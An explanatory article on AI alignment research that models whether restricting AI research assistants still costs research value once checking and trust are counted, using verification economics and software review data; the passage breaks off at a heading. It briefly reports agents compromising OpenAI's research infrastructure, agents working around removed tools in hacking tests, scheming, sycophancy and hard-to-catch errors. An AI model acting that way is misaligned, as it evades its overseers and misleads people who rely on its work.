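# Net research value of restricted AI assistants after verification and trust costs

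## What restricted research assistants are and what raw comparisons measure

Alignment research is the study of how to make an AI system do what the people using it want it to do. It concerns what a system tries to do more than how capable it is. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article about handing alignment research over to AI, gives the examples of a system that tries to obey but isn't capable enough to succeed and one that faithfully runs a scammer's phishing campaign. Both count as aligned. Much of the daily work resembles other machine-learning research. People write code, train or probe models, plot results and argue about what they mean. Some of the work is conceptual, closer to philosophy, and experiments can't settle it.

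Transformer estimates that roughly 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic risk from AI when OpenAI introduced its first GPT model, and about six times as many by 2025. AI companies expect their models to do a growing share of the work of building the next models, and a few hundred people could not keep pace with that. So the companies want AI to do the alignment research as well. But Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, points out that a system capable and empowered enough to be of real help would also be in a position to disempower humanity.

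A restricted assistant is an AI research assistant that its developer has deliberately limited in subject, knowledge, tools or freedom to act, so that it can do less harm. An unrestricted assistant is the same kind of system without those limits. It is usually an agent, a program that plans and carries out long tasks with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Restricted assistants produce less, but how much that matters depends on what happens to the output afterwards, because research is useful only once somebody has checked it or decided to trust it.

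### Four ways to restrict an assistant

A developer can restrict an assistant by subject, producing a narrow model that does well at a few kinds of task and poorly at the rest. Protein language models are an extreme case. They learn from protein sequences instead of human prose, so nobody could ask one to plan a cyberattack. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes an example closer to alignment research, a model that wrote critical comments on its own summaries to help human readers find more of the flaws. A narrow model can still be harmful. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies protein models because some of what they learn is dual-use, meaning it is useful for both medicine and weapons.

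Restriction by knowledge removes particular material from an otherwise general model. The most direct method is to filter the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did this with documents related to biological threats. A blocklist flagged suspect documents, a trained classifier reviewed them, and those it confirmed were left out of training. The aim is a model that knows significantly less about the filtered topic than an unfiltered model would, but about as much about everything else. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, instead of whole documents. Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge from a model that already has it.

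*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* also reviews a technique that confines dangerous knowledge to a small subset of the model's parameters during training, so that the developer can remove those parameters before release. This can yield two models, one with the capability for trusted users and one without. Comparing them would be an unusually clean test of how much a restriction reduces a model's usefulness. The token-level work raises the possibility of also filtering out material about alignment and evaluation, such as how honeypots work (tests that tempt a model to misbehave when it appears safe to do so). A model ignorant of honeypots might be worse at scheming against its developers, but it would also lack knowledge that alignment researchers use.

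Restriction by action leaves an assistant's knowledge in place but takes away the means of using it. The original ChatGPT, for example, could do little more than return text when a person typed a prompt. An assistant restricted this way has no tools and no persistence, so nothing it starts keeps running after it answers. The most restricted kind is the non-agentic model, which answers or predicts when asked and takes no actions towards goals of its own. Many partial limits fall between the chatbot and the free agent. Some apply to containers, the sealed-off software environments in which a model's commands run. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service that supplied containers for training and then restored it with much tighter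 limits.

Finally, a developer can cap the length of the task. The assistant may have every tool, but it stops after a fixed number of steps or hours and hands its work back to a person. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) halted coding agents after ten steps in one experiment. A scale from the research institute Epoch AI, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, gives a rough idea of where such a limit might fall in a laboratory. At level AL3, AI performs large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. A tight cap would keep an assistant near AL3.

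An assistant can have any combination of these restrictions. A chatbot without tools may contain extensive information about pathogens, while an agent with free access to a server may contain none. A finding about one restriction is therefore weak evidence about another.

### The 2022 plan and the move to agents

The idea that limited systems might be enough for alignment research can be traced fairly clearly to March 2022, when Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, proposed "a minimal viable product for alignment" on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He borrowed the term from the software business, where it means the simplest version of a product that does its job. Leike argued that it would be enough to build one sufficiently aligned system that speeds up alignment research, and to use it to align more capable ones, rather than solve alignment once and for all.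 The system need not be smarter than the best human experts, have access to the open internet, or reveal everything it knows, so long as it sometimes produces something helpful. He wondered what the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future language model would look like, and then the best of a million. Though he did not draw this out, a million ideas are useful only to someone who can find the best one, so the proposal depends on the sorting being practical.

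OpenAI adopted much the same plan in August of that year, in a statement that Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. They argued that alignment research needs only "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant domains, and that such systems should be easier to align than general-purpose ones or ones much smarter than people. Language models seemed especially suitable because, straight out of training, they are not independent agents with goals in the world. They also would not need unrestricted internet access, since many of the tasks involve only language or code. OpenAI expected human researchers to spend more and more of their effort on reviewing, because it believed that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it. Other researchers in the field disputed that belief from the start.

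The plan was to restrict assistants by subject and by action, but not by knowledge. The three authors considered it an advantage that language models come "preloaded" with what they learned from the internet, including human values.

The ambition grew in 2023, when OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. The team gave itself four years and planned to start by building a trustworthy, human-level AI alignment researcher. Leike and Sutskever described this plan around the time of AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an interview about it. The team later collapsed. Meanwhile, the laboratories built agents, which researchers now use constantly. Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organization ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By October, each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, eleven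 times the May level, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026).

When the 2022 plan was written, language models were non-agentic anyway, so keeping them that way required no sacrifice. A laboratory today would have to impose that restriction and give up whatever work the agents would have done.

### What a raw comparison counts

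The usual way to estimate how much research value is lost by restricting an assistant is to compare raw output, the quantity of work it produces before anyone checks it. The most direct measure is the number of tasks finished. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded without help at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success rates varied widely by type of task, with 79% for monitoring a training run, 35% for launching one, and 25% for tasks that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI cautions that some of the rise may reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegate.

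A success rate depends on how success is judged. For its September figures, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge the outcomes and excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain. This is sensible for a graph, but it probably removes many fuzzy tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which reasonable experts may disagree. Conceptual alignment work includes many such tasks, so this kind of success rate describes other research better than alignment research.

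Benchmark scores, another common measure, have the same bias, and it is more obvious there. Existing evaluations of AI research agents cover narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify, as AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out. Real research involves backtracking and results whose value is unclear for some time. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested agents on a task closer to real research, asking them to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of the human technique's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

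Scores also depend on the harness, the program that feeds a model its inputs and carries out its actions. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, with the benchmark operator's standard harness and 99.9% with a different one. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, led with the higher figure. This 37-point gap is larger than many of the effects one would want to attribute to a restriction.

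*Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, writes about 80% of the company's code. Changes recorded on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, rose from about a billion in all of 2025 to 275 million a week by the middle of 2026. OpenAI concedes that such figures are easy to gather but hard to interpret, because nobody knows how the amount of code relates to research progress.

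The ideal comparison would give the same model the same work with and without its restriction. A few such comparisons exist for tools. *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation* (2026) tested frontier models on writing Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. In the plain setting, the model read the problem and answered in text. In the agentic setting with tools, it received only the initial prompt and had to find the other files through Linux commands and submit its answer by editing a file. Most of the models did worse with the tools than in the plain setting. In several cases, an agentic setup without tools also did somewhat better than the one with them, which led the researchers to suspect the surrounding scaffold more than the tools themselves. The coding experiment with the ten-step cap had a similar result. On one task, writing single methods, an agent needed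 75 steps to match its score from answering directly.

The Verilog models had a harder job in the agentic setting because they had to find material that the plain setting gave them, so their results don't show that tools are useless. On hacking challenges, by contrast, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that AI agents performed slightly worse and used more tokens when testers removed their tools for running Python and shell commands. The agents mostly found simple workarounds, however, and the loss might have been larger had the restriction held. None of these experiments involved alignment research. Together they support only the conclusion that the effect of restricting action on raw performance varies with the task, and that for short, self-contained coding problems the restriction can leave performance unchanged or improve it.

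OpenAI has also published a measure of how a restriction affected computing use inside a laboratory. In August 2026 it confined Astra to higher-security environments. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2%, while increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the drop. The allocation data don't show how valuable the work on other models was compared with the work it replaced.

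### The claim and the main objection

All of these measures stop before a person starts working with the result. The claim examined here is that they therefore overstate how much research value a laboratory loses by restricting its assistants. The weaker form of the claim is that the gap between restricted and unrestricted assistants narrows once checking and trust are taken into account. The stronger form is that the gap closes, or reverses so that the restricted assistant is worth more. Even if the weaker form is true, the laboratory could still lose a great deal. Three considerations support the claim, and any of them could fail without the others.

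Restricted output may take less effort to check. A reviewer can read a short answer to a narrow question in one sitting, while an agent's week of work may run through dozens of files. Checking already takes up much of the effort when agents produce the work. When OpenAI and academic partners used coding agents to modernize old scientific software, much of the labour moved from writing code to verifying results, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which would leave additional output waiting for review.

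Restricted output may also contain fewer careless errors. According to Infobae, some of OpenAI's own researchers complain that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop", low-quality work that needs close review before anyone builds on it. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher interviewed by Transformer, attributes slop to overconfidence combined with sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. An assistant with a smaller job would ideally have fewer chances to skip steps or hide gaps in its work, but this is still only a hope, since a chatbot can be sycophantic too.

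Nobody can check everything, so people have to accept some results because they trust the source, and they give a result less weight if they don't. An assistant that lacks the tools or the knowledge to carry out a plot gives less reason for suspicion than one that has both. Direct evidence of trustworthiness would be better, but the researchers Transformer asked knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research on its own.

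The main objection is that restriction may remove the contributions that matter. If solving alignment depends on a few hard insights, or on long projects that only an agent could complete, then reliable answers to easier questions do not bring a solution much closer, even if they are easy to produce and check. In 2022, OpenAI acknowledged a version of this objection among the limitations of its own plan, saying that the least capable models that can help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless they are properly aligned. In that case, any assistant restricted enough to be safe would be too weak to help, however easy its work was to review.

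## How to calculate net research value

Weighing easier checking and greater trust against lower output requires measuring all three in the same units. Kuhle (2026) provides most of what this requires in *AI-Augmented Research*. The paper covers scientific publishing at a time when AI makes papers nearly effortless to write, but checking a proof or a data set still takes hours. Readers can ignore a paper, use it without checking, or check it and use it only if it passes.

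### Ignore, trust or verify

Let V be the value of using a correct result and D the damage from using a wrong one. Kuhle gives each author a reputation ρ, the probability that a paper by that author is correct. A check costs c. In the main version of the model, a check never misses an error, but a footnote allows for imperfect checks, which have probability η of catching an error when there is one.

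A reader who ignores a paper gets 0. A reader who trusts it gains V if it is correct and loses D if it is wrong, so the expected payoff is

ρV − (1−ρ)D.

A reader who verifies it also gains V from a correct paper. The damage now occurs only if the paper is wrong and the check misses the error, but the reader pays for the check in every case:

ρV − (1−ρ)(1−η)D − c.

The payoff of verifying minus the payoff of trusting is η(1−ρ)D − c. Verifying is therefore better than trusting when the damage a check is expected to prevent, η(1−ρ)D, is greater than the cost of the check, c. A check is a poor use of time if the paper is almost certainly right, if an error would do little harm, or if the reader would probably miss the error anyway. Trusting is better than ignoring when ρ is greater than D/(V+D). This threshold is 0.5 if a wrong result does as much harm as a correct one does good, and 0.9 if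 it does nine times as much harm.

Suppose V is 1, D is 5, and a perfect check costs 0.2. Readers should then ignore papers with less than a 20% chance of being correct, trust those with more than a 96% chance, and check the rest. If the cost rises to 0.5, only papers with a 50% to 90% chance are worth checking. If it rises above about 0.83, no paper is worth checking, and readers should trust papers with more than about an 83% chance of being correct and ignore the rest.

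Doctors have long used a rule of this kind. A doctor who suspects tuberculosis can withhold treatment, test the patient, or treat without testing. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. Their formula for when to treat has the same form as D/(V+D), where D is the harm of treating a healthy patient and V is the benefit of treating a sick one. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* adds that a further test is useful only if its result could change the decision. Likewise, reviewing a research result is wasted effort if the team will build on it whatever the reviewer finds.

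Kuhle models human authors, some of whom write with AI. He doesn't compare kinds of assistant, so applying his rule to them extends it. The extension treats ρ as an assistant's reliability, the share of its outputs that are correct. It keeps the reader's side of the model and drops the half in which authors decide how much to write based on whether anyone will read it, because a laboratory decides how much work to give an assistant.

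### From a price to a limit on hours

The cost c is hard to use because few laboratories could say what an hour of a good reviewer's attention is worth. Kuhle derives that value from scarcity. A check takes κ hours, and all readers together have A hours. If A is large enough to check everything, an extra hour is worth nothing and checks are effectively free. As papers multiply, each hour becomes more valuable and the cost of a check rises. But readers still check only A/κ papers, however many arrive, unless AI also makes checking faster.

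When comparing two assistants, it is simpler to leave out the price and cap the number of outputs reviewers can check at A/κ. Subtracting c as well would count the same hours twice. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that a limit of this kind will hold for the whole economy, because machines can increase their output much faster than people can increase their capacity to verify it. The paper points out that the first AI products to catch on produced chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds.

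Suppose an assistant produces n outputs in a week and reviewers check m of them, where m is either n or A/κ, whichever is smaller. Its net research value for the week is then

m × [ρV − (1−ρ)(1−η)D] + (n − m) × [ρV − (1−ρ)D].

If either bracket is negative, it counts as zero, since people can always ignore the outputs concerned. Raw output n affects the total only when reviewers have time to spare or when output is worth using unchecked.

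### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real pair of assistants. A laboratory has 40 reviewer hours a week. A correct result is worth 1 unit, a wrong one does 5 units of damage, and both assistants are right 70% of the time.

| | Unrestricted assistant | Restricted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs per week | 40 | 15 |
| Checking time (κ) | 4 hours | 2 hours |
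| Detection rate (η) | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Outputs checked | 10 | 15 |
| Value of each checked output | 0.4 | 0.625 |
| Net research value per week | 4.0 | 9.4 |

Reviewers have time to check 10 of the unrestricted assistant's 40 outputs. On average, 7 of those are correct and 3 are wrong, and reviewers catch 2.4 of the wrong ones. The other 0.6 do damage of 3, so the net value for the week is 7 − 3, or 4.0. Checking all 15 of the restricted assistant's outputs takes only 30 hours. About 10.5 are correct, and the 0.225 wrong ones that reviewers miss do damage of about 1.1, so the net value is about 9.4. The unrestricted assistant produces 2.7 times as many outputs, but the restricted assistant's net value is 2.3 times as high.

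A laboratory does better to discard the 30 unchecked outputs, even though most of them are correct. Their reliability of 0.7 is below the trust threshold, which is 5/6 here, and using an unchecked output is worth 0.7 − 1.5, or −0.8. A laboratory that used all 30 would lose 24 and end the week at −20.

Even if the restricted assistant's outputs were no easier to check, taking 4 hours each with a detection rate of 0.8, reviewers would get through 10 outputs from either assistant and both totals would be 4.0. The unrestricted assistant's extra output would have no value because nobody would have time to check it. Halving the checking time alone raises the restricted assistant's total to 6.0, better detection alone raises it to about 6.3, and both together raise it to 9.4.

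### When the result reverses again

The example assigns the same value, V, to a correct output from either assistant. This favours the restricted assistant, because the point of an unrestricted one is that it can attempt more ambitious work. If V differs, the unrestricted assistant comes out ahead again once one of its correct outputs is worth more than about 1.77 correct restricted ones. If its V is 2, its ten checked outputs are worth 1.1 each, for a total of 11.0.

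This break-even value assumes that D stays at 5. If more valuable results also do proportionately more damage when they are wrong, the break-even value rises to about 2.34. A few very valuable outputs could raise the average to either figure, provided they were among the ten that somebody checked.

Other changes to the example have large effects too:

| Change to the example | Unrestricted | Restricted |
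|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 9.4 |
| Correct unrestricted output worth 2 | 11.0 | 9.4 |
| 160 reviewer hours a week | 16.0 | 9.4 |
| Reliability of 0.9 for both | 20.0 | 13.1 |
| Damage of 1 | 18.4 | 10.3 |
| Damage of 20 | 0 | 6.0 |

Extra reviewers raise only the unrestricted assistant's total, because the restricted assistant's reviewers already have ten hours left over. The two totals become equal at about 94 reviewer hours a week. Restriction therefore loses more research value in a laboratory with many qualified reviewers than in one with few.

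If reliability is 0.9, or damage is only 1, unchecked output becomes worth using. All 40 of the unrestricted assistant's outputs then count, so its lead in raw output matters again. If damage (D) is 20, the unrestricted assistant's reviewers miss too many errors for even its checked output to be worth using, but the restricted assistant's checked output is still worth using.

The total can change quickly near one of these thresholds. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reports a similar effect in a model of a worker who decides whether to delegate a task to AI and how carefully to check the output. A tiny difference in the worker's ability to spot errors can switch the best choice from doing the task by hand to delegating it, or from delegating with checks to delegating without them. A laboratory whose estimates put it near a threshold can't be very confident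 about which side it is on.

### The inputs that are hardest to know

The detection rate is probably the hardest to measure. Calculating it requires knowing the total number of errors, so researchers plant errors and count how many of them reviewers find. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes controlled trials of ordinary peer review in which reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors or weaknesses.

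The rate may be even lower for work by agents. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) generated a paper from an agent's research on predicting the effects of protein mutations and planted errors that misrepresented what the agent had done. Four reviewers who had an hour with the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. Another four, who also had the research records and an AI agent for searching them, found an average of 3.5 each. The gap is large, though the exact figures don't mean much with only four people in each group.

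In the worked example, checked output from either assistant is worth using only if the detection rate is above 0.53. If reviewers did no better than those in the peer-review trials, the laboratory should ignore both assistants' output. But the trial results can't be used directly as η, because they give the share of errors found, whereas η is the chance that a check exposes a wrong output. *To Err Is Human* (2025), which used an AI checker on published machine-learning papers, found an average of 4.66 mistakes in each, and a paper with several errors gives a reviewer several chances to notice a problem. If a reviewer catches each serious error with probability 0.3, and one is enough to reject the paper, then a paper with four serious errors would be rejected 76% of the time. But many mistakes are too small to matter, and a reviewer who finds one of those may still let a false conclusion through.

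Planted errors may also differ from natural ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested AI reviewing systems on them. The best system caught 71. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. How closely this mix of errors resembles the mix in real papers is unknown. Planted errors may be especially unlike the errors agents make. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect training on human approval to leave mainly the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

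Detection also depends on how long the reviewer spends, so η and κ are linked. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from search theory in which the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with the time spent checking. If that formula holds for the unrestricted assistant's outputs, cutting each check from 4 hours to 2 lowers the detection rate from 0.8 to about 0.55. Reviewers would get through 20 outputs a week instead of 10, but the week's total would fall from 4.0 to about 0.6. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a large volume of AI research may pressure reviewers to hurry in this way.

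V and D are also hard to know, because research results have no price. Medicine has the same problem even though its outcomes are easier to count. According to de Rooij and colleagues, calculations show that doctors should treat suspected tuberculosis once its probability reaches 2% to 3%, but doctors asked for their own threshold say 20% to 50%. The calculated figures imply that treating a sick patient does 30 to 50 times as much good as treating a healthy one does harm, while the doctors' answers imply a ratio between one and four. De Rooij and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that doctors weigh harm they cause more heavily than harm they fail to prevent. Two laboratories could easily disagree as much about the damage from a false alignment result.

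D also varies too much between research outputs to be captured by a single value. A mislabelled plot may waste an afternoon. In most fields, later work eventually exposes more serious errors, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't count on this. An overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake, and the damage might be catastrophic. V varies just as widely. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a project in which AI screened 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Of 200 candidate solutions graded, 63 were correct but only 13 were meaningful.

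Reliability is easier to estimate because every check gives some evidence about it, but that evidence builds up slowly. Suppose reviewers check ten outputs perfectly and find that seven are correct. A 95% confidence interval for ρ then runs from about 0.35 to 0.93, which includes the trust threshold in the example. Showing that output needs no checking can take much longer. Lijo gives an example in which finding an error takes five minutes on average and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile unless fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong, and a worker would have to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that the rate is that low.

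Overestimating an assistant's accuracy is worse than underestimating it. In Lijo's model, believing that an assistant makes a tenth as many errors as it does can cause almost five times as much loss as believing that it makes ten times as many. He also ran a small experiment in which an AI reviewer checked AI-written financial briefs. When he told the reviewer that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs. With accurate information, it let none through.

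A laboratory could time its own checks, but *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that every later reader who needs to verify a result has to check it again. In one trial covered by *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, reviewers spent a little under two hours on a manuscript. If five teams each spend 4 hours checking an output before building on it, the total is 20 hours, and a difference in κ between two assistants also grows fivefold.

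Reviewer hours may not be fixed either. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models reviewers who volunteer their time according to how much they expect it to contribute to science. In the model, when research becomes easier to produce, good work becomes harder to pick out, so an hour of reviewing establishes less and reviewers offer fewer hours. A laboratory that pays its reviewers has more control than a journal, but its best people may not want to spend their weeks reading work that they mostly reject. If they find other things to do, A falls just as the supply of output grows.

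### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that reviewers never reject a correct result, but real reviewers do. Litvak's test did not measure how often AI reviewers raise false alarms. If reviewers in the worked example wrongly rejected a tenth of the correct outputs, each checked output would lose 0.07 of its value. The formula also gives no value to an output with a caught error, although a reviewer can often repair it or send it back. In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker redoes the task whenever a check finds an error. Leaving out repairs probably understates the value of ambitious work that is nearly right.

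The calculation also leaves out what reviewers learn about the assistant, beyond whether one result is correct, each time they check its work. This knowledge is useful in later weeks. Reviewers in the example check 15 restricted outputs a week and 10 unrestricted ones, so they would need about 24 weeks to complete 352 checks of the restricted assistant and about 35 weeks for the unrestricted one. But a laboratory that works only with restricted assistants learns little about how far it can trust unrestricted ones. If it expects to need those eventually, that knowledge could be worth more than the results themselves.

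The formula values each output separately, but research results build on one another. In the example, about 92% of the unrestricted outputs that pass review are correct, compared with about 98% of the restricted ones. That difference is small for a single result, but if a project depends on five results, the chance that all five are correct is 66% with the unrestricted assistant and 90% with the restricted one. Some errors affect more than one project. Bowkis and colleagues describe a scenario in which agents invent a flawed measure of alignment and other agents optimize against it, passing the flaw on to all the research that uses the measure. Good results also build on one another, and an unrestricted assistant might produce one that makes a series of later projects possible.

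The five-result calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but outputs from the same assistant may well be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). The papers are reassuring if they are independent, but if all ten rest on one mistaken assumption about how such models behave, they may provide little more evidence than one would. The formula gives the same total either way, because it adds up expected values and subtracts D separately for each error. This is a serious gap if wrong results do more harm when they agree, since a contradiction would give somebody a reason to look again. Kuhle treats shared errors separately, in AI summaries of a literature. Restriction doesn't obviously help, because a restricted assistant's outputs also come from one model and one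 set of training data.

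## Measured gaps between what AI produces and what people can use

The best measurements of how much AI output gets used come from software, because programmers leave better records of what happens to their work than most researchers do. GitHub logs every commit (a saved set of changes), pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project's shared code, normally reviewed by a colleague) and release to users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined these logs with data on AI use to follow more than 100,000 developers from commit to release.

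### From code written to software used

The developers used three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a programmer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the programmer, and autonomous agents work on tasks without supervision. Demirer and colleagues matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, because a control group from the same week would have included many people already using AI privately. With all three generations of tools, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code, opened 2.5 times as many pull requests and made 2.8 times as many commits, but only 1.3 times as many releases.

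Released software may still find no users. In three of the four app marketplaces in the study, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new applications has risen since the middle of 2025. But total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a growing share failed to reach even a modest audience. Either the additional applications are poor or people need longer to discover them, but the data don't show which. Counts of new software packages don't measure use either. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reports that after coding agents arrived, growth in new packages jumped to 23% on PyPI, the main public collection of Python code, and to 123% on its Rust counterpart. The paper cautions that these figures don't establish how much more usable software exists or whether agents caused the rise.

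Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop between commits and releases to the work people still do in between. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between these inputs, so more code is a poor substitute for missing review or testing. If the two inputs have equal weight at a stage and human effort stays fixed, doubling the incoming work raises that stage's output by about 21%. Doubling it again brings the total gain to 25%, and further increases cannot raise the gain above 26%.

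Checking can't account for the whole drop, because that human work also includes deciding what to build, fitting the pieces together and getting the result to users. A release may also contain more than it used to, in which case counting releases understates the gain. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, which could bias the comparison, although adopters had shown much the same trends beforehand as the developers they were matched with.

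### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer, within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026. The company did not cap spending on AI tools and had many new projects, so its results are probably close to the best case.

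By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure from early 2025. Some of that rise may have come from company-wide changes. After adjusting for those, the researchers' main estimate is that AI raised output per developer to 1.46 times its earlier level. Two stricter methods gave smaller estimates of the average effect of adopting the tools, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

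The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, partly because more people were writing code, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. These figures imply that the number of pull requests without human review rose roughly ninefold.

Much of the remaining review was cursory. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, while silent approvals roughly doubled. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, however many arrived, which resembles the fixed limit on checking assumed in the calculation of net research value. But the company still merged most of the work that its reviewers had no time to examine, and the merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%.

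This caused no obvious problems. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports similar results for public projects, where developers reverted 1.1% of the commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 1.6% of human commits. If unchecked work is usually this good, the larger raw output of unrestricted assistants is worth more.

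This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people revert only the errors they notice, and they were checking less. He et al. treat the flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out slower damage. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, which found that organizations with more AI use delivered more software but delivered it less stably. That study was also observational. Skipping checks is less risky in software development than in alignment research, because faulty software often crashes or annoys somebody.

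Review of AI developers' own code has also declined somewhat. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 public repositories of AI research and development code. Somebody other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. Among people the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

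On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting most new submissions to its open source bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. According to an opinion piece in Observer, Google cited a surge in automated reports, most of them invalid. Its engineers and the volunteers who maintain the software were spending their days sorting through these reports instead of fixing vulnerabilities, so the extra output probably reduced the amount of useful work that got done. Google couldn't ignore the reports without losing the genuine ones among them. A laboratory is in a better position because it decides how much work to request from its assistants, while anyone hoping for a bounty could send Google as many reports as they liked.

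### Hours saved and hours spent checking

Another way to measure the time spent checking AI output is to ask people how they spend their time, but their answers can be badly wrong. METR (2026), a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, notes in a survey of AI use that participants in its early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on their working time by an average of 40 percentage points. In that randomized trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they used AI, so they must have believed it had made them about 20% faster.

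The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. He and colleagues suggest two further reasons why their result looks so different. First, the METR developers worked on mature code, and at the company AI raised output by 44% in newer repositories but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Second, the gain in output grew over time, from about 12% when a developer started using AI to a doubling after roughly nine months, so a short trial would have missed most of it.

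The mistaken beliefs may have outlasted the slowdown. In METR's May 2026 survey, its own staff reported smaller increases in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier result. An early look at respondents' published work also suggested that the highest estimates were too high.

With that caution, surveys indicate that checking takes up a substantial part of the time AI saves. Achim cites a 2026 survey by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues in which 46% of the scientists who said AI saved them time reported spending more than a quarter of the savings on checking its output. If their estimates are right, the other 54% kept at least three quarters of the savings. Office workers described a heavier burden in a survey covered by the Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work*. They estimated that AI saved them about 11 hours a week and that they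 spent more than six hours checking output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. If the 11 hours don't already account for that work, fewer than five remain.

People may also spend less time checking AI output than they should. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) sorted scientists' accounts of how they checked AI-written code. In 52.8% of them, the scientist ran the code to see whether it produced errors. Only 19.4% mentioned reading the code, and 7.5% mentioned comparing its output with a known result. Code that runs without errors can still compute the wrong thing. Surveys may therefore overstate the time AI saves and understate the time proper checking would take, both of which make the net gain look larger than it is. Lijo recommends counting the errors in work done with and without AI, since timing the work doesn't measure them.

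### Whole research projects

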